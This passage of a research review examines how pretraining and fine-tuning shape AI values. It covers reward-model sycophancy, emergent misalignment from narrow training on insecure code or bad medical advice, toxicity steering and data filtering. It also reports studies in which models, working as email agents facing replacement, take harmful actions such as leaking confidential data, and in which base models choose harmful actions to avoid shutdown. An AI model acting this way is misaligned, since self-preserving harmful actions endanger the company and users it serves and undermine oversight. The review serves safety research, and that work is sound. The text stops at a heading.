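| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Allen Institute for AI | 58% |
| DeBERTa | OpenAssistant | 63% |

Switching between Llama and Qwen at the same size and with the same training pipeline made a difference of 7 percentage points, while switching the pipeline and keeping Llama made a difference of 27. For this bias, preference training seems to matter more than the choice between two similar base models. The comparison is only approximate because each reward model was tested on a different set of questions, those it could already answer.

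Fein and colleagues reduced a reward model's biases about length and expressions of uncertainty by removing one direction from its final internal state. The same method failed for sycophancy because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. We would expect this if the reward model's features mix agreement with accuracy, but the result doesn't show whether the mixing came from pretraining or preference training.

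### The missing experiment

These results don't isolate the effect of the pretraining objective, because every base model in the studies by Christian and colleagues and Murthy and colleagues learned to predict the next token. DeBERTa had a different objective, but it is also older and smaller, and its reward model was trained on different comparisons, so its 63% can't be attributed to the objective.

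No published study seems to have taken models that differ only in their pretraining objective, given them identical preference training, and compared their values. Three studies come close in different ways.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, added a second pretraining stage to a next-token model. Given a reference answer, the model learned to score another answer from the same language model higher than one from a different language model. They then fine-tuned it on human rankings and used it as the reward model to train a chat model, whose average over 20 benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 63.2. With a reward model that skipped the extra stage, the chat model reached 60.8. The extra stage added new text as well as a new loss, so a fairer control would have trained on the same text with next-token prediction. The benchmarks also measured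 ability rather than values.

In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) built reward models from ModernBERT, a masked-prediction model with up to 400 million parameters. Separate models for chat, reasoning and safety averaged 86.4% on a standard test of reward models, against 91.0% for a Llama-based model with 70 billion parameters. Pan warns that the comparison is uneven, partly because the small models were given both answers at once, but the results do show that masked models can learn from preference data. Samuel and Charpentier trained 470-million-parameter models on the same text with different mixtures of next-token and masked prediction. These are about the same size as Pan's models, so they could serve as base models for the missing experiment on how the pretraining objective affects a reward model.

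An experiment comparing pretraining objectives would need several pretraining runs for each objective. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, using the same objective and corpus. The five differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. Reward models built on them were almost equally accurate on familiar data. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time, on both summaries and assistant replies. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, and using larger models did not eliminate this gap.

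Suppose we measure how often a reward model favours accuracy over agreement when the two conflict, and this rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds. With five pretraining runs per objective, the difference between the averages for two objectives has a standard error of 5 × √(2/5), or about 3.2 points. A gap of less than about 7 points could easily be due to chance.

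## Why can training on one narrow behaviour change a model's conduct in general?

Fine-tuning a model to give bad answers in one field can make it give harmful answers in unrelated fields too, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The best-supported explanation is that training can strengthen a general tendency towards harmful answers more easily than a tendency limited to one topic. If every training example is a bad answer to a medical question, "give harmful answers" fits the data as well as "give harmful answers to medical questions". Critics have since found that the strength of the effect depends heavily on the data, the model and the method of measurement.

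### From insecure code to general misconduct

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave the first demonstration in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and no warning about them. The tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight ordinary questions that the researchers had selected and that were unrelated to code, for example by asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of 48 questions, the tuned model's rate was 6%. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate on the selected questions was about 50%.

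Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same insecure code did not either when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Because the flaws were the same with and without the request, Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the answers matters more than their content.

The loss of earlier safety training is unlikely to be the whole explanation for why narrow training changes a model's general conduct. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, which had no safety training to lose. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a web-programming task. It then gave misaligned answers more often than the instruction-tuned version did. The exact rates are doubtful, because a line of code that displays "join my cult" could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

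### Teaching only the narrow behaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why a model learns a general behaviour when its training data show only a narrow one. They first needed a model that had learned only the narrow behaviour, which was surprisingly difficult to produce. In their early experiments, a chat model trained on bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

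Adding good answers on other topics gives the model examples that distinguish bad medical advice from bad advice in general, but no mixture tested taught it the narrow behaviour alone. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Reducing that share to a twelfth removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

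A penalty did work. The researchers trained the model to minimise

total loss = next-token loss on bad medical answers + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other topics

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty on changed predictions. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a small λ, a model could seem to have learned only the narrow behaviour, but when the researchers scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning, they found general misalignment that had been present at a level too low to notice. With a larger λ, scaling up the changes did not produce general misalignment.

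The model can therefore represent and learn the narrow concept. Its preference for the general one is a bias, in the sense used earlier for the diagonal network, and does not limit what the model can learn.

### What each solution costs

Soligo and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions in four ways, for fine-tuning methods ranging from a single vector added to the model's internal state to a larger set of added weights.

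- **Loss.** The general solution had a lower loss on the bad medical advice itself, even after the researchers rescaled each solution to its best size.
- **Norm.** The norm is the overall size of the change to the model. The narrow solution usually needed a larger one to reach its lowest loss.
- **Stability.** The researchers replaced part of each solution with random noise at right angles to it. For any given amount of noise, the narrow solution's loss rose more.
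- **Influence on pretraining text.** The general direction had more influence than the narrow one on the kind of text the model saw in pretraining, which suggests that the model already used it when predicting ordinary text.

A generally harmful model fits a training set of bad medical answers better than a model that answers badly only in medicine. The narrow model has to recognise that a question is medical before it answers badly. This extra step cannot improve its fit, because a training set made up only of medical questions never rewards it for holding back elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose the general model always gives the next word of the bad answer a probability of 80%, for an average loss of 0.22. The narrow model gives it 90% in 95 cases out of 100, but fails to recognise the topic in the other five and gives it 0.1%. Its average loss is 0.45, about twice as high, although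 it does better in most cases. Language models are very good at recognising medical questions, however, so rare failures of this kind may not explain the whole gap.

A simple linear model, also not from the paper, shows why the narrow solution would be larger and less stable. In this model, a typical medical question and a typical question on another topic are vectors of length 1 with cosine c between them. Fine-tuning adds a vector w, and the shift towards harmful answers on a question is the dot product of w with that question's vector. The shortest w that produces a shift of 1 on the medical question has length 1, and it also produces a shift of c on the other question. If the shift on the other question must be zero, the shortest w that still produces a shift of 1 on the medical question has length 1/√(1 − c²).

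| Similarity of the questions (c) | Shift on other topics without a penalty | Length of the narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 3.20 |

Noise proportional to the length of w disturbs the narrow solution more than the general one, for the same reason. At c = 0.8, the noise typically changes medical answers 1.67 times as much under the narrow solution.

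Soligo and colleagues also removed the penalty from models that had learned the narrow solution and continued training them on the medical data. The models became generally misaligned. Under the linear model, this would happen because the next-token loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing w along the medical vector, and each further unit of shift on medical questions adds c units on the others. Only the penalty had been cancelling the shift on the other questions. When the researchers instead added the penalty to a generally misaligned model, it eventually learned the narrow solution. A developer who wants a narrow change therefore has to keep the penalty in place for as long as training continues.

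The linear model assumes that a single change can make answers harmful on every topic. If pretraining had not produced a general feature for this, a language model would have to learn bad medical advice and bad financial advice separately during fine-tuning. Soligo and colleagues leave open why language models develop such a broad and efficient representation of misconduct. One plausible reason is that villains, cranks and swindlers in ordinary text tend to be unreliable about many things, so one general feature helps predict what they say across topics.

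### Was the general feature there before?

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a feature in a 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed identical answers twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful. The difference between its internal states gave a small set of directions for each of four topics. These sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

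Removing the directions from the model's internal states throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning used something already present in the model. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so this intervention does not separate the two concepts as the KL penalty did. Since the model had already been instruction-tuned, the directions might also come from that stage rather than from pretraining.

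There is some evidence that training on different kinds of bad advice also changes the same components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked attention heads by how far each moved the model's internal state towards misalignment, and three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. In a test with only nine questions, restoring the original output of the top five heads cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one.

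Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, connect the effect more directly to pretraining. They used a model's internal states before the harmful fine-tuning to predict how well it would later answer particular questions. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variance, whether the states came from the instruction-tuned model or from the pretrained model it was built on. They also varied the learning schedule for one model and dataset to see whether some runs would reach a narrower solution. None had clearly better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

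### Changing what the model saw in pretraining

Unlike the experiments above, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) changed the pretraining itself. The researchers trained a small network from scratch on an artificial language. Each prompt was a sequence of symbols from one of several "domains", and each task had two valid answers. In the easiest task, one answer was the last item of the sequence and the other was the first. The researchers arbitrarily called one answer aligned and the other misaligned.

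They pretrained four networks on data in which misaligned answers made up between 32.5% and 100% of the examples. They then trained each network to give aligned answers in every task and domain, and after that trained it briefly on misaligned answers to a single task in a single domain. The table shows how often the networks then gave misaligned answers in the other combinations of task and domain. The relative spread is this rate divided by the rate in the combination used for the final training.

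| Task in the final training | Misaligned answers elsewhere | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 15% to 18%, with no clear trend | About 0.27 to 0.31 |
| Hardest | Rose from about 7% to 15% | Rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 |

More exposure to misaligned answers in pretraining made little difference for the easy task, but roughly doubled the spread for the hard one. Misaligned answers left over from pretraining are unlikely to explain this, because the same four networks were used for both tasks and leftover answers would have raised the rates for the easy task too. Askin and colleagues suggest that a network needs earlier exposure to build the features that let a hard behaviour spread.

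This experiment was small, with one network for each level of exposure and only two tasks, which differed in kind as well as difficulty. Its "misaligned" answers had no harmful meaning, and it varied only the pretraining data, not the objective.

Evidence from natural language suggests otherwise. *Alignment Pretraining* trained four models, whose pretraining text differed in how it discussed AI, on three harmful-advice datasets. Every dataset made all four models misaligned, including those that had behaved best beforehand, and no type of pretraining text was consistently more protective. The two results are compatible if the relevant feature represents human misconduct in general, since changing the text about AI would leave most of a corpus's examples of misconduct in place.

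### How general is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code, running the training twice for each. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs, and three more did in one run. Misalignment also tended to appear late. At the last checkpoint before it appeared, models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so stopping early would have avoided most of the problem. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because the model they tracked kept improving at the coding task after misalignment had begun.

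Training on bad medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models misaligned, on average after only 39% of the task. Stopping early could not prevent this without losing more than a tenth of what the model had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that harmful medical advice is much closer in meaning to their test questions about safety and harm than insecure code is. Their title therefore fits the code experiments better than the medical ones.

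In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain the spread of misalignment mainly by how similar a test question is to the training data. They measured this similarity as distance in the original model's internal states. Closer questions drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation for single questions would be weaker, because they averaged answers over groups of questions at similar distances and reported the best layer for each model. Changing only the format of the data, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

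Li and colleagues also dispute the claim by Soligo and colleagues that different harmful datasets lead to the same internal direction. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

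These findings are evidence against a single switch for evil that any harmful dataset would turn on, but they are consistent with general changes being easier to learn than narrow ones. In the linear model above, the shift on another question equals its similarity to the training questions, so harm should be weaker on less similar questions, as Li and colleagues found. "General" here means general across questions that the model represents as similar. In Askin and colleagues' language models, the type of task mattered more than the topic. After training on bad advice about one subject, the harm spread readily to advice about other subjects, but less to summaries.

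In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, in eight models trained on 13 datasets. They found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in quite different ways. They also warn that the rate depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for a bad score, and that some apparent misalignment may instead be a loss of ability. Researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data, so nobody has yet compared them under the same conditions.

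### Recovery and the length of answers

If models can easily learn general misconduct from narrow data, they might learn general good conduct just as easily. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first seemed to find a dramatic example of this. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned, and then on safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples were enough to restore its behaviour, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again.

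The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched their lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared. The difference in length therefore explains the apparent speed and permanence of the recovery, but not the original misalignment, which the researchers reproduced. They still consider the phenomenon brittle, partly because the changes in behaviour did not consistently come with the sudden internal changes that earlier work had linked to misalignment.

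The evidence for slower recovery is stronger. Askin and colleagues retrained misaligned models on 4,100 good answers from a single combination of topic and task, about a hundred times as many examples as in the apparent rapid recovery. In most cases, misalignment fell almost to zero on a broad set of questions, whichever combination they used. These models had extensive safety training before the harmful fine-tuning, so the good answers may have restored conduct they had already learned. The experiment doesn't show that narrow examples could teach such conduct to a base model.

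## Do changes to the pretraining data or loss make a concept easier to control later?

Changing the pretraining data can make a concept easier to control, and sometimes adding unwanted text helps. When researchers steered small language models away from abuse, the models trained on some abusive text became less abusive than those trained on clean text. Removing text works better when the aim is to keep a model from learning something at all. Changes to the loss have also reduced unwanted output, but the main evidence comes from very small models and concerns what they write more than which features they have.

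### How entangled is a feature?

In a crowded network, feature directions overlap (superposition). Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of feature i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Each direction v has length 1, so the product is the cosine similarity of two directions. The sign doesn't affect the measure because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones do.

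When N features have to share M dimensions and N is larger than M, some pair must overlap by at least

√[(N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)]

For 12 features in four dimensions, the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. It isn't always reachable. The best arrangement of these 12 directions is three sets of perpendicular axes, which gives every feature an entanglement of 0.5.

Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers with a four-dimensional internal state on sequences from three repeating patterns, which together supplied 12 features. They varied the share of data from one pattern. When that pattern was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the average of the others, about 0.8. So even the common features overlapped much more than necessary.

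### Adding abusive text

A filtered web corpus contains little abuse, so a model trained on it may represent toxicity along directions that it mostly uses for other things. To test this, Li and colleagues trained models with the 1-billion-parameter Olmo architecture from scratch, all with next-token prediction. Every model was trained on the same 20 billion or so tokens of clean web text. The researchers added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that it made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total.

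They trained a linear probe on each attention head to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. The probes' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the 25% model than in the clean one, but more heads reached a high accuracy. Those heads matter most for steering because it uses the 30 most useful heads, shifting their output away from toxicity while the model writes. The table shows the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of two sets of prompts. It also shows the models' loss on ordinary text, which rises when steering damages the model.

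| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
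| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With steering of equal strength it was less toxic, but strong steering also raised its loss more, so comparing rows with a similar loss is fairer. The 4chan model's advantage is large on ToxiGen, where it was less toxic with weak steering than the clean model was with strong steering. On the other test, the advantage is small at low steering strengths and disappears at a loss of about 2.85, where the clean model was slightly less toxic.

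As the share of 4chan text grew beyond 10%, toxicity after steering rose again, although it stayed below the clean model's. Preference training with DPO followed a similar curve on ToxiGen, with scores of 38.9 for the clean model, 27.5 at 10%, 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%. Supervised fine-tuning hardly benefited, with scores varying by at most two points. Li and colleagues don't explain why toxicity rose again, and they advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

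Li and colleagues measured entanglement directly only in the tiny transformers. In the larger models they measured how well probes worked, which is related but different. 4chan posts also differ from ordinary web pages in slang, length and format, so the models may have learned a clear feature for that style of forum post. Adding 10% of text from a polite forum would have been a useful control.

### Removing knowledge

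Many developers instead filter harmful text out of the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology that experts consider a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents that contained several terms from a blocklist. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The filtered models scored at chance on the version of the biology test that was hardest to pass by guessing, and their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

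The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning can still teach a model what pretraining left out, but here its slowness was a practical obstacle. However, the models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand them.

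Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as their test case. They tested two versions that left medical tokens out of the loss, one that kept the tokens in the text and one that replaced them with a placeholder. With the placeholder, an unfiltered model could match the largest filtered model's loss on medical text using about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The gap widened with model size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

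### Should the model not know, or know better?

These results seem to contradict the experiment with 4chan. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of what the developer wants to prevent. Knowledge of a laboratory technique is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so removing them removes the knowledge. Abusiveness is a tendency that doesn't depend on rare facts. A model trained only on polite text still learns the words needed for an insult, and filtering may mainly deprive it of a clear concept of what to avoid. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

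A model may also be able to refuse questions on a subject it knows nothing about. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with placeholders refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

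Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model can easily separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it has not. Recognising toxicity is harder because abuse mostly uses familiar words. They also found that linear probes on the filtered models separated medicine from other subjects nearly as well as probes on an unfiltered model, but had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to avoid medicine, but would find it hard to allow one branch of it and forbid another.

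Most values depend on distinctions of this finer kind. A model has to recognise deception to avoid it, and it has to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion for feedback to penalise the first and reward the second. Filtering out every manipulative conversation could leave the model without the feature that this feedback depends on, although no one seems to have run that experiment. The aims conflict most directly when one document serves both. For example, a fraudster's script teaches both how a scam works and what one looks like.

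Rewriting such documents is a possible compromise. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes recasting harmful topics as educational material and turning the worst web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested different starting points for this material, using models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The researchers added the rewritten material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until they added it, the models trained only on safe text.

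Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, and those given the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. Introducing this material from the start instead made safe and harmful text easiest for a linear probe to separate, especially when the harmful text carried a warning tag. Those models were also the safest when a search procedure discarded continuations that the model predicted would be followed by the warning tag.

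So the model with the most extractable concept of harm was the safest when something used that concept, but not by default, much as the 4chan model was less toxic only after steering or further training. Models that started on safety documents earlier also saw more of them in total, so timing was not the only difference, but safety did not simply rise with the number of documents. In attacks that searched for harmful prompts automatically, the search worked better on models that had started later.

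### The order of pretraining

The order of training data can affect whether two skills share mechanisms within a network. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string, depending on the examples in the prompt. The even schedule split the data equally between the two tasks throughout training, while the uneven schedule started with 90% last-symbol copying and steadily reduced it to 50%. All 100 networks on the uneven schedule learned both tasks properly, compared with 22 of 100 on the even schedule.

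The researchers then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one task and keep doing the other. Networks from the even schedule often refused both, particularly early in fine-tuning, while those from the uneven schedule rarely refused the wrong one. The difference seems to depend on whether the two tasks shared components. Replacing the output of the second attention layer with its average reduced the even networks' accuracy to 52% on first symbols and 43% on last symbols. In the uneven networks, accuracy fell to 2% on first symbols but stayed at 99% on last symbols. Refusal training acted mainly on the components that already performed each task, so it could not easily affect one task alone when both relied on the same ones.

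The uneven schedule also changed the total amounts, since about 70% of its examples would have been last-symbol ones. A second experiment avoided this problem. Networks learned an artificial language with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". The share of sentences that broke the rules either stayed at 40% or rose from 5% to 80%, so both groups saw about the same total number of violations. After fine-tuning on correct sentences only, both groups almost never broke a rule when writing freely. But when a prompt called for a particular rule, the networks trained with the rising share gave the wrong answer a lower probability, even though violations had dominated the end of their pretraining.

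If this holds for language models, concepts that appear together throughout pretraining might be harder to adjust separately than concepts that appear at different times. That would be relevant to accuracy and agreement, but Bruijns and colleagues say it is unclear how far the effect extends to larger models, which learn many tasks at once.

### Early exposure

Further fine-tuning can also remove a concept that a model learned through fine-tuning. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 million parameters first on general web text, then on text about music, then on chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed part of the music text into the web text.

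When music training continued until it stopped helping, all the models were about equally good at music text immediately afterwards. After the chemistry stage, the models whose pretraining data included music text had kept more of that ability. This benefit did not come only from extra data. With the total amount of music text fixed, moving some of it into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after the music stage but better after the chemistry stage. Early exposure also helped when the skill was following instructions and when the models had a billion parameters.

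The explanation uses a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest features first and leaves the weakest near zero. If a feature has strength β in the special data, and these data make up a share α of pretraining, its effective strength in pretraining is α × β. Suppose β is 10 and the network learns only features stronger than 0.5. The network then forms the feature if the special data make up more than 5% of pretraining. Without early exposure, the feature's strength is zero and stays at zero, as in the diagonal network. The network can then learn the new skill only by altering features that other tasks also use, and the third stage of training overwrites these shared features. A specialised feature survives because the third task never activates it.

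The result suggests mixing some value training data into pretraining so that later fine-tuning does less damage. But Feng and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and measured prediction loss, not behavior. An unwanted skill learned early would presumably also last longer.

### Changing the loss itself

The experiments on early exposure and order all kept next-token prediction as the loss. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared several ways to bring preferences into the objective in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.3 billion tokens for three aims: avoiding offensive text, not leaking personal information, and following a style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code.

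| Objective | Treatment of low-scoring text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Leaves out documents with a low average score | Large reduction in unwanted output, but the largest loss of general ability on two of the three tasks |
| Conditional training | Keeps it, with a marker for "bad" in front | Best overall balance |
| Unlikelihood | Penalises the model for predicting it | Worked well for offensive text, only slightly for the others |
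| Reward weighting (two versions) | Gives it less weight in the loss | Small reduction, with a considerable loss of ability |

Conditional training puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before every sentence and minimises

loss = −log p(marker 1, sentence 1, marker 2, sentence 2, …)

The model learns from all the text, and users put the "good" marker at the start of the prompt. This reduced the average toxicity score of its output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. After fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks, the model also came closest to the performance of an ordinary one, which suggests that it had kept most of the useful features. Unlikelihood training instead adds −log(1 − p), multiplied by a constant, to the loss for each token of a bad sentence, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 times the constant, while one with a probability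 of 0.1 adds 0.11 times the constant.

Starting conditional training early also helped with personal information, where lower scores are better. Models trained this way from the beginning scored 0.0013, those that switched to it halfway through scored 0.0018, and those that switched for the last tenth of training scored 0.0023.

The markers are extra text, so conditional training could also count as a change to the data. The objectives that more clearly altered the loss, unlikelihood and reward weighting, were less reliable. Korbak and colleagues scored the unwanted property directly during pretraining, so their experiment doesn't show which concept a model would later learn from ambiguous feedback.

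Newer methods extend the idea. *Introspective X Training* (2026) puts one of five quality labels, or a written critique, before each document and includes it in the loss. A model can ignore such markers when the surrounding text already makes the continuation obvious. To address this, *Steerable by Design* (2026) feeds the desired and undesired properties in through a separate encoder and splices documents together to make the text less predictable. It also adds a second loss for predicting the properties of the next segment. Because this loss directly rewards the network for representing properties the developer has named, *Steerable by Design* comes closest of these methods to an objective designed to make chosen concepts extractable.

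*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) departs furthest from ordinary pretraining. The model writes its own continuations of a document, and an already trained model judges their safety, accuracy and quality by comparing them with the original text and an improved rewrite. Reinforcement learning then rewards the continuations judged better. The resulting base model has already learned from the judge's preferences before value fine-tuning begins, and it could inherit the judge's biases as well as its standards.

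## Can documents about intended values settle what ambiguous fine-tuning teaches?

Documents that a model trains on before fine-tuning can determine which of two values it learns from ambiguous examples. But a few later examples that favour the other value can undo most of this effect, and reinforcement learning sometimes removes it. The model learns from the documents by ordinary next-token prediction, so these experiments change the data but not the objective.

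### Giving the reasons before the examples

Examples of good conduct rarely reveal the reason for it. Some developers write the reasons down, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in the constitution for its model Claude. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, teach a model the contents of such a document before it sees any examples:

1. The developer writes a spec that describes how the model should behave and why.
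2. A language model turns the spec into a large and varied collection of documents that discuss it.
3. The base model trains on these documents with the usual next-token loss.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of the intended behaviour.

They tested the method on deliberately trivial chats in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, American things, or just the taste. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by a fondness for America. They trained a separate copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

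The copies generalised differently. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed these values less strongly. Both copies came from the same base model, so the difference must have come from the documents.

### Agents that face replacement

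Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. Each fine-tuning example was a single question and answer, with no tools or emails. These models had been instruction-tuned before they trained on the documents.

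| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) | Harmful actions, Qwen3 (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples, depending on the model and the type of example. But Qwen3 did about as well without the documents when it trained on enough examples with written reasoning. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the method's advantage might not last through heavy reasoning training, although by then both versions scored so close to zero that the test could no longer distinguish them.

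Explaining the rules also made Qwen2.5 less likely to misuse them. After training on a spec containing only rules, the model reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding many detailed subrules cut this to 12%, and adding the reasons behind the rules cut it to 2%.

### What a model learns about AI

A spec describes one model, but ordinary pretraining text also contains a lot about how AI systems behave, much of it fiction about machines that turn on people. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether such text changes a model's behavior. Tice and colleagues pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They trained the first on normal text and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added about 1% synthetic documents to the normal text. AI systems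 behaved well in the third model's synthetic documents and badly in the fourth's.

The researchers then asked each base model to choose between two actions as an AI assistant. The harmful action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown.

| Text about AI | Harmful choices, questions used to write the documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45% | 40% |
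| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Normal, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Normal, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second column of results is the better evidence, because the synthetic documents did not cover those questions. Good examples still had a large effect on them, while bad examples had none.

Part of the difference remained after both models went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on normal text. The questions were about deception and the pursuit of power, while the later safety data mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language. Later training therefore gave little guidance on the choices in the test, so the model's earlier expectations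 about AI could still affect them.

The model with bad examples also ended up less misaligned than the one with normal text, which resembles the benefit of toxic pretraining text described earlier.

Developers may not need to repeat pretraining to get this effect. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base training led to harmful choices 15.2% of the time after the later stages, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout. But Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, used no reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and measured only choices between two written options. A model can learn which option an admirable AI would choose on a written test without behaving that way when it has real tools.

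### A trial on Gemini

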